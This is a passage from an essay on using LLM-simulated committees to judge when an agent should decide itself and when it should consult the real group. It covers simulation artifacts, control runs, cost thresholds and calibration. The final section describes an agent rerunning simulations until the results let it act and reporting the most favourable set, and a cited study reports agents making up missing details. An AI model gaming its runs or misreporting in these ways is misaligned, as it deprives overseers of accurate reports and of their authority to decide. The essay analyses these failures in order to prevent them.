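The real panel's support barely changed during deliberation, and the panel recommended resuming construction. All six simulated panels ended with a majority for halting it. The sealed monologues also produced a majority for halting, so discussion among the members can't have caused it. In the runs shown in the last column, the software reminded each agent of its respondent's real initial answer at the start of the debate. Five of the six panels then favoured resuming, mostly because agents took the side they were told to take.

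All six models correctly stated the panel's recommendation when asked directly but still simulated the opposite, so memory of the real outcome doesn't explain the errors. The agents did have much less information than the citizens, who met for three days and could question experts. Their personas were also less detailed than a good persona for the treasurer would be.

The real panel deliberated only once, so researchers can use the poll to detect an error in a simulation's average but not in its spread. To check the spread, they would need many real groups that discussed the same question. They could start with the online event described earlier, in which 60 small rooms discussed one agenda, and simulate each room to see whether the simulated rooms end up as far apart as the real ones did.

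A committee that meets regularly offers more decisions to compare. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, meets eight times a year. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) simulated the committee's members with agents that study economic data, debate the options and vote. The best version correctly predicted 93.75% of the decisions in 2023 and 2024, which would be 15 of 16 meetings. This is far better than the result for the nuclear panel, but the models' training data may have included accounts of those Fed meetings.

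Even a genuine success rate like this wouldn't validate the spread. *MiniFed* (2024) reports that the real committee usually ends hours of debate with a unanimous vote, and that this was hard to reproduce with the models of the time, so each simulated agent voted for the option it liked best. A simulation can therefore predict the decision without reproducing how the members reach it. In *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025), agents see each other's decisions one after another, so that design could also be rerun with the members in different orders.

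### People and models hearing the same debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared how people and language models respond to arguments. Two AI debaters argued about little-known facts in science and technology, and a judge decided which one was right. Among people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it.

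The results for models were more mixed than the title suggests. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. When the researchers told half of the AI judges to start with a false belief about the topic, two of the five commercial models improved significantly, but Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false belief fell from 13% correct to 8%. So a persona's written beliefs can be very hard to shift, even with good arguments.

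The researchers also let judges discuss the debates in small panels. In panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, 25% of those in the minority changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 54% of the minority and 5% of the majority changed their answer. The grants agent should therefore not tell its simulated members to reach agreement if the real committee only votes.

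Judges who were right gave in more often than judges who were wrong when the panel used identical models, but less often when it mixed models. So the choice of models can determine which side of a simulated committee gives in, even though that choice has nothing to do with the real members.

### Which flaws shrink the spread and which inflate it

A simulator artifact is a feature of the simulated discussion that comes from the model or the software and not from the group. These are the main ones that affect the spread:

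| Artifact | Usual effect on the spread | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Personas too alike | Too small | The initial majority is too large to overturn |
| Shared leaning of the model | Too small | Every order drifts to the same answer |
| Deafness to other members | Too small | An early argument can't change later votes |
| Personas too different | Too large | Members have further to move, so it matters more who moves whom |
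| Exaggerated first-speaker bias | Too large | The opening speaker decides more often than in a real meeting |
| Amplified noise | Too large | Chance differences in wording grow into different decisions |

First-speaker bias is an artifact only to the extent that it is stronger in the simulation than in the real committee. The same goes for noise, because real people also give different answers on different days.

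Simulated members may also overreact to information about the group. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), groups had to coordinate their guesses using numerical feedback. Groups of language models tended to overcorrect, while human groups mostly undercorrected. A simulated committee that sees a running vote tally might therefore swing more than a real one.

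Shimao and colleagues showed that turning down the model's randomness doesn't reliably fix amplified noise. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that some models even varied more between runs at temperature zero than at certain higher settings.

Some artifacts, such as *agreement drift*, a slide towards agreeing with the statement under discussion, can change the spread in either direction. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had 100 agents discuss in pairs whether a ship is still the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. In one setup, 70 agents strongly disagreed at first, 30 strongly agreed, and everyone talked only to agents from the other camp. Most agents ended up agreeing or mildly agreeing when they ran on a small Llama model, but with a small Gemma model, opinions barely changed unless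 the agents knew what their neighbours thought.

The experiment used only one statement, so it doesn't show whether the Llama agents tended to agree with any statement or favoured that particular answer. If the model in the theatre simulation favours funding, runs will tend to end in funding whatever the order or wording, and the spread will be too small. If it tends to agree with any statement, it may accept both "we should fund this theatre" and "we should refuse this application". The two wordings will then produce opposite decisions, and the spread across wordings will be too large. This is another reason to have the agents choose between funding and refusing under every wording.

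Group size also affects the spread. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which pairs of agents score points by choosing the same word from two options. In small groups, early chance events often determined which word everyone adopted. Above a certain size, all the groups that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

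A group's preference could even be the opposite of its members'. Individual Llama agents preferred one word of a pair, but groups of six or more settled on the other. Choosing words is much simpler than deciding on a grant, although a version with short written justifications showed similar effects of group size. It would still be unwise for the agent to add simulated members to a committee of five in the hope of a clearer answer, since the decisions might become more consistent only because the group is larger.

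### Why opposite errors may not cancel

A simulation with both kinds of flaw could get the spread about right on average and still be useless for individual decisions. Suppose the committee receives ten applications, and the real members would be evenly split on five and unanimous on the other five. In the simulation, a shared leaning makes the first five look unanimous, while amplified noise makes the other five look split. The average spread is exactly right, but the agent asks the committee about the wrong five applications.

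Even in a single case, one error may be far too small to offset the other. Suppose the real committee would fund the theatre in 60% of possible meetings. The model is biased towards generosity, so each simulated member has an 80% chance of favouring the grant. If the members decide independently and the majority wins, the simulated committee funds the theatre in 94% of runs. Noise that turns runs into coin tosses would have to affect about 77% of them to bring the figure back down to 60%.

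The effect of one error can also depend on another. First-speaker bias has little effect if the members already agree. In the earlier anchoring example, the treasurer wants to give £1,000 and the others want to give £2,000, and the grant has a standard deviation of £176 across her five possible places in the order. If her persona is too similar to the others and she wants to give £1,800, the standard deviation falls to £35, and the theatre gets at least £1,897 whoever speaks first. Stronger first-speaker bias can't restore the original spread, because the standard deviation would be only £80 even if everyone adopted the opening speaker's figure.

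If the errors cancel, the simulation can get the total spread right while misrepresenting what causes it. The real committee might be like the earlier one, with a 90% chance of funding the theatre when the secretary speaks before the treasurer and a 30% chance otherwise. A simulation with a lot of noise and members who ignore one another might give a 60% chance in either order. If the secretary always speaks first, the real decision is fairly predictable, but the simulation makes it look unpredictable.

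This also means fixing one flaw can make the spread less accurate. A developer who removes most of the noise but leaves the personas too alike will get very consistent decisions, and may mistake that consistency for agreement within the committee.

### Control runs

The agent can't measure these artifacts from ordinary reruns alone, because each rerun contains all of them at once. It needs control runs that change one part of the simulation:

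| Control | What changes | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Asking again | Members answer twice without writing or hearing anything in between | Unstable individual answers |
| Sealed monologue | Members write, but see only their own turns | The influence of other members |
| Restated positions | The prompt reminds members of their initial view | Drift away from that view |
| Opposite starts | All members start in favour, then all start against | The model's leaning |
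| Another model family | A different company's model plays the same members | Effects specific to one model |
| Simultaneous replies | Members don't see each other's messages until the round ends | The effect of speaking order |

The agent should use neutral wording when asking again. Hao and colleagues found that models changed 8.8% of their answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

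The sealed monologue is probably the most useful control for measuring path sensitivity, because speaking order can't affect members who never hear each other. If the monologues scatter as much as the ordinary discussions, most of the spread may come from unstable individual opinions. If the monologues nearly all end in funding and the discussions are split, the members must be influencing each other. The agent can also check its statistics by assigning each monologue to one of the speaking orders and calculating the between-order variance as usual. The result should be close to zero after the noise correction. If it isn't, something else differs between the batches, such as the time of day when the agent ran them.

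Restating agents' positions can stop them from changing sides at all. In Jang and colleagues' debates, 48% of GPT-6-sol agents changed sides when nothing reminded them of their initial answer, and none did when a single line restated it. The reminder seems to work through the agents' own statements. In a related test, agents who had opened by arguing for their assigned side never left it, but 47% did when the researchers hid the agents' own turns from the final poll. Members who never change sides can't be swayed by the first speaker, so a small spread in this control doesn't show that the real committee's decision is stable. A decision that still changes with the order is more informative, because members forgetting their own positions can't have caused the change.

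The agent can use several model families in two ways. It can have one model play the whole committee, then repeat the test with a model from another family. If the first committee always funds the theatre and the second always refuses, each looks perfectly stable, and only the comparison shows that the decision depends on the model. The agent can also mix models within one committee. This makes the members less alike, but the treasurer may then seem stubborn only because the model playing her rarely changes position in any role. The agent would have to rotate the models among the members to find out.

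Simultaneous replies remove the speaking order but not the reading order, because the messages still appear in some sequence. Carro and colleagues used this format because earlier work had found that judges of sequential debates can favour the second speaker. In their panels, they randomised each judge's place in the transcript and reversed the order in the second round. If the grants committee's decisions vary just as much with simultaneous replies, who speaks first is unlikely to be the main cause.

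These controls take about as much computation as the reruns, but the agent doesn't need every control for every application. It could test for leanings and compare model families on a few typical cases whenever the model or the personas change. The sealed monologues are worth repeating for each difficult application, because the influence of other members varied so much between questions in Jang and colleagues' debates. Twelve monologues would add 240 calls to the theatre's case.

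## Using the spread to decide when to consult the group

Suppose the agent has finished its reruns and control runs, and 12 of 20 discussions ended in funding. To turn Yudkowsky's rule of not guessing into a cutoff, the agent has to assign numbers to the harm of a mistake and the burden of asking.

### The cost of a mistake and the cost of asking

Let p be the chance that the agent's choice differs from what the committee would decide, L the cost of that mistake, and c the cost of asking. An agent that acts loses p × L on average. An agent that asks always loses c, but it avoids the mistake because the committee makes the decision itself. So the agent should ask when

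p × L > c, or p > c/L.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived a rule of this kind for pattern recognition systems that can reject an input instead of risking a wrong answer. The threshold depends only on how bad a mistake is relative to a consultation, so the committee can set it by saying how many consultations it would accept to prevent one wrong decision. If it would accept ten, the threshold is 10%.

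If the simulation matched the committee perfectly, the next meeting would be like one more run, and p would be the share of runs that don't end in the most common outcome:

| Majority among the runs | Chance of a mistake | Expected cost of acting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 4 | 1 | Ask |
| 85% | 15% | 1.5 | 1 | Ask |
| 97% | 3% | 0.3 | 1 | Act |
| 97%, but such majorities were right in only 80% of past cases | 20% | 2 | 1 | Ask |

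In the last row, the agent has compared the simulation with past decisions, so it should use 20% as the chance of a mistake, however closely the new runs agree.

The agent only needs to know which side of the threshold p is on. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if the system needs a probability above 80% to act, it makes no difference whether the probability is 88% or 96%.

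One mistake may be worse than the other. Suppose funding the theatre against the committee's wishes is 4 times as bad as asking the committee, and wrongly refusing is 10 times as bad because the theatre would lose its hall. The agent should then fund the theatre if the chance of committee approval is above 75%, refuse if it is below 10%, and ask in between. If asking is more than half as bad as the worse mistake, the agent should never ask, because the more likely of two options is wrong at most half the time. This might be the case for a £50 grant if asking would require a special meeting.

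Asking can also give the wrong answer. The agent might email the members and follow the majority of those who reply within two days, which could differ from what a full meeting would decide. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the rule for this situation, in which the system should hand over a decision when its own expected loss exceeds the other decision-maker's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. If the email poll matches the meeting 95% of the time, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5, and the threshold rises to 15%.

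### Holding the money

The agent can also set the money aside until the next meeting. Suppose the committee meets in four weeks and the owner of the hall will wait six. Reserving the money might count as 0.2 and an extra agenda item as another 0.2. The total is then 0.4 instead of 1, so the threshold falls to 4%. The agent can therefore bring to the meeting many cases that wouldn't justify contacting everyone separately.

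If the owner will wait only two weeks, holding the money has the same effect as refusing. With a 60% chance that the committee would have funded the theatre, the expected loss is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so asking the committee now is much better. A smaller step, such as paying the owner a refundable deposit, might also work.

Lin and colleagues note that help is most useful before an irreversible step, since such a step removes options. They also discuss why the chance of a mistake may not be enough to decide when to ask. Two grants could each have a 20% chance of being wrong, but asking about one the agent has already paid will do much less good.

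Sometimes the agent can act on part of the decision. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, propose that an agent should act when one action is acceptable under every preference the user might have, and ask when there is no such action. If half the runs end in a grant of £2,000 and the rest in £1,000, the agent could pay £1,000 now and ask about the remainder. If all the runs end in refusal, but some because of the budget and others because of the theatre's age, the agent can refuse the grant but should still ask which reason to give the theatre.

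### When the runs agree and are wrong

A large majority of the runs can still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to exam questions that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from language models, with 50 answers per question in each run. On a set of graduate-level science questions, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Agreement predicted correctness in every combination of model and test, but with rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.59.

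More recent models do better. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it or reordering the options, which is close to what the grants agent does. When the models' agreement across versions scored at least 0.8 out of 1, 5.8% of the answers were wrong, compared with 33.7% when it scored lower. Low agreement was therefore a useful warning of error, and a system with a 10% threshold could reasonably have acted on the high-agreement answers taken as a whole.

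However, 60% of the wrong answers were in the high-agreement group, because that group contained about 90% of all answers. In 78% of these cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version, so more reruns of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped. Comparing the two models would have caught fewer errors than hoped, because both were consistently wrong on 159 items, about 3.5 times as many as expected if their mistakes were independent.

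Agreement is especially misleading where models have learned a common misconception. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used a 2024 method from Farquhar and colleagues to measure semantic entropy on questions that people often get wrong. A randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A simulated grants committee could make a similar mistake if the model has learned how grant committees usually treat new groups and this committee treats them differently.

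In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) tested whether changing the order of multiple-choice options adds anything to a model's own confidence as a sign of error. They used a very small model with 0.6 billion parameters. Its probabilities for the options ranked a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one 68% of the time. Asking again with the options in shifted order raised this to 73%. But asking again takes extra computation, and when Khan and T accounted for that in deciding which questions to pass to a larger model, the original probabilities worked better.

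All these questions have correct answers that don't depend on anyone's preferences, so the error rates can't be applied directly to a committee. *Towards Transparent AI Grading* (2025) is closer to the committee's case because it compared semantic entropy with disagreement among human graders. Entropy predicted the disagreement moderately well, but in one example it was zero even though the graders disagreed. The experiments with simulated groups showed that personas that are too alike can also produce no spread when the real members disagree.

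### The closest test of the whole procedure

No published study seems to have tested the whole procedure, in which an agent reruns a simulated group in different orders, asks the real group when the outcomes vary, and then counts the mistakes. The closest is probably *From Debate to Decision* by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), which takes debates between three language models and adds a rule for when to act and when to ask.

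The models debated exam questions over four rounds, giving a probability for every option in each round. The researchers averaged these probabilities and then used conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a list of plausible answers. To set a cutoff, they first ran the debates on questions with known answers and found a value that the correct answer's probability would reach about 95% of the time. For a new question, the system lists every option that reaches the cutoff. It acts if there is only one and passes the list to a person if there are several. In 2023, Ren and colleagues had used the same method in KnowNo, a system in which robots ask for help when too many plans remain plausible.

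Of the questions on which the three models initially disagreed, 23.9% ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. An agent that acted on every unanimous result would have made all these mistakes. The researchers compared several rules on the questions that ended unanimously:

| Rule for passing the question to a person | Wrong unanimous answers flagged | Right unanimous answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
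| Conformal prediction leaves several options | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| The top option's average probability is below 95% | 79.4% | 26.8% |
| Entropy is above a tuned threshold | 80.0% | 35.1% |

The simple thresholds did about as well as conformal prediction, so the grants agent can reasonably use a threshold based on spread. The advantage of conformal prediction is its guarantee that the list contains the right answer about 95% of the time on average, as long as new questions resemble the ones used to set the cutoff.

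The results varied by subject. In law, the conformal rule flagged 97.5% of the wrong unanimous answers but also 95.9% of the right ones, so a person would have had to answer nearly everything. In maths, it flagged only 11.4% of the wrong unanimous answers. An agent that has worked well on routine grants therefore needs another check before it handles other matters, such as complaints.

The experiment leaves out important parts of the procedure. The models answered simultaneously in each round, so there was no speaking order to change, and no person answered the flagged questions. The researchers also had several hundred questions per subject for setting the cutoff, while most small committees have far fewer past decisions to use.

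### Checking the simulation against past decisions

The grants committee can at least provide the right kind of test cases, which are past applications that it had to discuss. The agent's developer collects these, hides the decisions, and builds each persona only from material written before the meeting in question. Otherwise the treasurer's persona might contain the vote it has to predict. The agent simulates each case with the same orders, wordings and number of runs that it would use for a new one, then compares the most common outcome with the real decision.

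Suppose there are 40 such cases:

| Majority among the runs | Past cases | Matched the committee | Share of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–69% | 8 | 5 | 38% |
| 70–89% | 10 | 8 | 20% |
| 90–100% | 22 | 21 | 5% |

The developer can plot the share of matches against the size of the majority. If the simulation is well calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal. If they lie well below it, as they did in Ding's plot for GPT-4.1, the majorities look more reliable than they are. Plotting the share of matches against the spread gives the same information, but the curve should fall as the spread grows.

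With a threshold of 10%, the table suggests acting only on majorities of at least 90%. But one mistake in 22 cases is weak evidence, because the true rate could be as high as 20% at the 95% confidence level. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10%, the agent needs 29 cases with no mistakes, or 46 with one. Until then, it can ask the committee about every case and record its prediction beforehand. That would take at least nine months if the committee discusses ten such cases at each quarterly meeting.

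The developer also needs a simple prediction for comparison. If the committee funded 32 of the 40 applicants, a program that always predicted funding would match its decisions 80% of the time. In the Federal Reserve simulation by Hou and colleagues, interest rates stayed the same after nine of the 16 real meetings, so always predicting no change would have been right 56% of the time.

Hou and colleagues' method is otherwise a good model for the check. They gave the agents economic data available two days before each meeting and simulated each meeting five times. In the best version, the agents cast their own most common vote 93.33% of the time. But the published averages don't show whether votes varied more for the meeting that the simulation got wrong, which is what the grants agent would need to know.

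A more detailed check also uses the views that members held before the discussion. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gave each agent the answer that a real participant had chosen before the discussion. Agents could speak or pass, and the turn order changed between replays. The model groups overstated how much people came to agree. If the grants committee recorded its initial votes for a few cases, its agent could run the same test to find out whether errors come from the personas or the simulated discussion.

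The simulation may also be more reliable for one outcome than for the other. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of image classification, Chow's rule no longer gives the best results when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and separate thresholds for different classes can do better. If the simulated grants committee approves too many applicants, the agent might need a 98% majority to fund an applicant but only 90% to refuse one. However, estimating two thresholds requires more past cases.

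Past cases may be easier than new ones, because the committee often writes a rule after a difficult decision. The agent also stops getting feedback on its confident predictions once it starts acting on them, since the committee then decides only the uncertain cases. Sending the committee a random tenth of the confident cases as well, without revealing the prediction, partly solves this. It is probably the best protection against runs that agree on a wrong answer, because it compares them with the committee's decision instead of with more runs.

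### Whether agents ask when they should

Experiments suggest that dropping the threshold and letting the agent ask whenever it thinks it needs to isn't reliable. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of information from each of 300 programming and database tasks. Agents could ask for this information through a tool, where another language model gave a stored answer if the question was relevant. The researchers counted a task as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

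On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% when given all the information but 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. It asked about 61% of the missing pieces, and 54% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3% and asked about 14% of the missing pieces. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask. Newer models may well do better, and Trinh and colleagues found that training improved a smaller model's judgment about asking.

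The agents often noticed a gap only after they had started work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the missing pieces when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. Simulating the discussion might similarly help the grants agent notice gaps, for example if the secretary's persona asks whether the clubs' earlier years count.

Separating the decision to ask from the rest of the work can also help. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) used one part of a system to look for missing information and another to write code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system solved 69.4% of programming tasks with incomplete instructions, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. It also asked fewer questions on simple tasks than on complex ones.

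In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had models report separately how confident they were in their next action and whether the request was incomplete. A model asked a question if its doubt about the request passed a threshold. The models were tested in a simulated household where half the tasks were incomplete, and a combined score measured whether they asked when necessary and didn't ask otherwise. Averaged over five models, the score was 73% higher than when models gave a single confidence number, and 36% higher than when they gave a single number and kept a record of their earlier confidence.

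With training, the agent in *CLEAT* (2026) reached even higher rates, asking for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and judging correctly whether to ask in about 84% of all cases. But these experiments mostly concern one user who knows what they want. A committee may not have an answer until it meets, so its agent may need to ask even when the request is complete.

### What to ask the committee

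If the agent doesn't know who will speak first at the real meeting, the share of the variance due to speaking order doesn't change its chance of a mistake. The two simulated committees from earlier each fund the theatre in 60% of runs, but order explains 37.5% of the variance in one and none in the other. For either committee, the agent's best guess has a 40% chance of being wrong, so it should ask both.

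The order share can still help the agent decide what to ask. If the first committee tends to refuse whenever the treasurer speaks before the secretary, the agent can test whether this comes from the treasurer herself or from her argument that new groups often fold. If it is the argument, the decision may depend on a fact the theatre can supply, such as whether it has enough money for next year. The agent could add that fact to the application and rerun the whole set, perhaps without consulting the committee. If the members are deferring to the treasurer, more facts may not help, and it makes more sense to collect written votes before anyone speaks. When order has no effect, the agent has no such clue and may just have to ask the committee whether to fund the theatre.

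Lin and colleagues describe a general way to choose a question, which is to pick the one that maximises

H(θ) − E[H(θ | answer)].

Here θ is what the agent wants to know and H is the entropy of θ, so the formula gives the expected reduction in uncertainty. The agent should ask only if this reduction outweighs the burden of asking.

For the first committee, the agent could ask the chair whether the secretary or the treasurer will speak first. The answer would reduce the entropy from 0.97 bits to 0.68 bits on average. But the chance of a mistake would still be 10% if the secretary goes first and 30% if the treasurer does. Neither is below the 10% threshold, so the agent would still need to consult the committee in both cases.

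The agent should also avoid vague questions such as "Does anyone have concerns about this application?" According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), models tend to ask generic, safe questions unless their training rewards them for reducing uncertainty. A specific question such as "Do the drama clubs' years before the merger count towards the two-year rule?" would be more useful, and the answer would also apply to the next merged group.

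### The agent's question is also a framing

The real consultation follows only one path, and the agent chooses the starting point. If the agent asks "Should we make an exception for this theatre?", the committee may refuse a grant it would have approved had the question been worded differently. The agent then gets a clear answer that partly reflects its own choice of words.

The reruns can at least show which wordings and arguments the agent should be careful with. The agent can ask whether to fund or refuse, set out the main arguments on both sides, and vary their order between members. It can also collect private answers before the discussion and keep its own prediction to itself until the vote. If these precautions would change the committee's normal procedure, the agent should get the committee's agreement first.

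The real committee may be as sensitive to the path as the simulation, so no wording of the question removes the problem completely. The reason to ask the committee anyway is that its members have the authority to decide.

The loss from a mistake, L, depends partly on the committee. Some committees would be angry if an agent settled a close case for them, even if they might have reached the same decision. Others would be content with either outcome and would rather not discuss it. For these committees, L may be so small that the agent should act without consulting them, despite the wide spread. The agent can't tell from the reruns which kind of committee it has, so the committee has to say.

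### Too many questions

Each consultation uses up some of the members' patience. If members begin to answer without reading, the agent gets worse decisions and may not notice. Trinh and colleagues account for this by penalizing irrelevant questions in their scoring. An agent that finds 80% of the missing information by asking 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5%.

The simplest adjustment is to raise the cost of asking with every question. If the first question in a quarter costs 1 and each later one costs 0.25 more than the one before, the threshold rises from 10% for the first to 20% for the fifth. But the agent might then consult the committee about an application in January and decide an equally uncertain one by itself in March. The order in which people applied would affect how they were treated, which is an undesirable form of path dependence.

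It is usually better to collect questions and ask them together than to consult the committee about each one separately. If contacting the committee costs 0.8 and each question adds 0.2, five separate consultations cost 5, while one consultation with five questions costs 1.8. The average cost per question falls from 1 to 0.36, so it becomes worth asking about less doubtful cases. If there are still too many questions, the agent can ask about the cases with the highest expected loss. It should also record general answers as new rules, so that the committee doesn't have to decide what to do about mergers every quarter.

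Current agents probably ask too few questions more often than they ask too many. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which models asked too few questions, especially in longer conversations, and made up the missing details.

### Choosing reruns that favour acting

An agent that wants to finish its work could keep rerunning the discussion until the results let it act. In the earlier example, a simulated committee that funds the theatre in 80% of runs has a 7% chance of passing a test that requires at least 19 approvals in 20 runs. If the agent can try five sets of 20 and report the best, the chance rises to 30%.

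This can happen even when nobody intends to cheat. A developer might discard a run because the treasurer "sounded wrong", but keep equally odd runs that ended in funding. An agent might rewrite a persona after a surprising refusal, or look for more facts about the theatre only when the first results are unfavourable. Adding a fact is legitimate, but the agent should then rerun the whole plan and keep the earlier results on record.

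The committee can prevent most of this by approving the procedure before the agent sees any results. The procedure should specify the orders, the wordings, the number of runs, when to stop early and how to handle failed runs. The software should draw any random orders itself and log every run, including excluded ones. The committee should also decide how much weight to give the trouble of consulting it, because an agent that sets this weight itself can always justify not asking.
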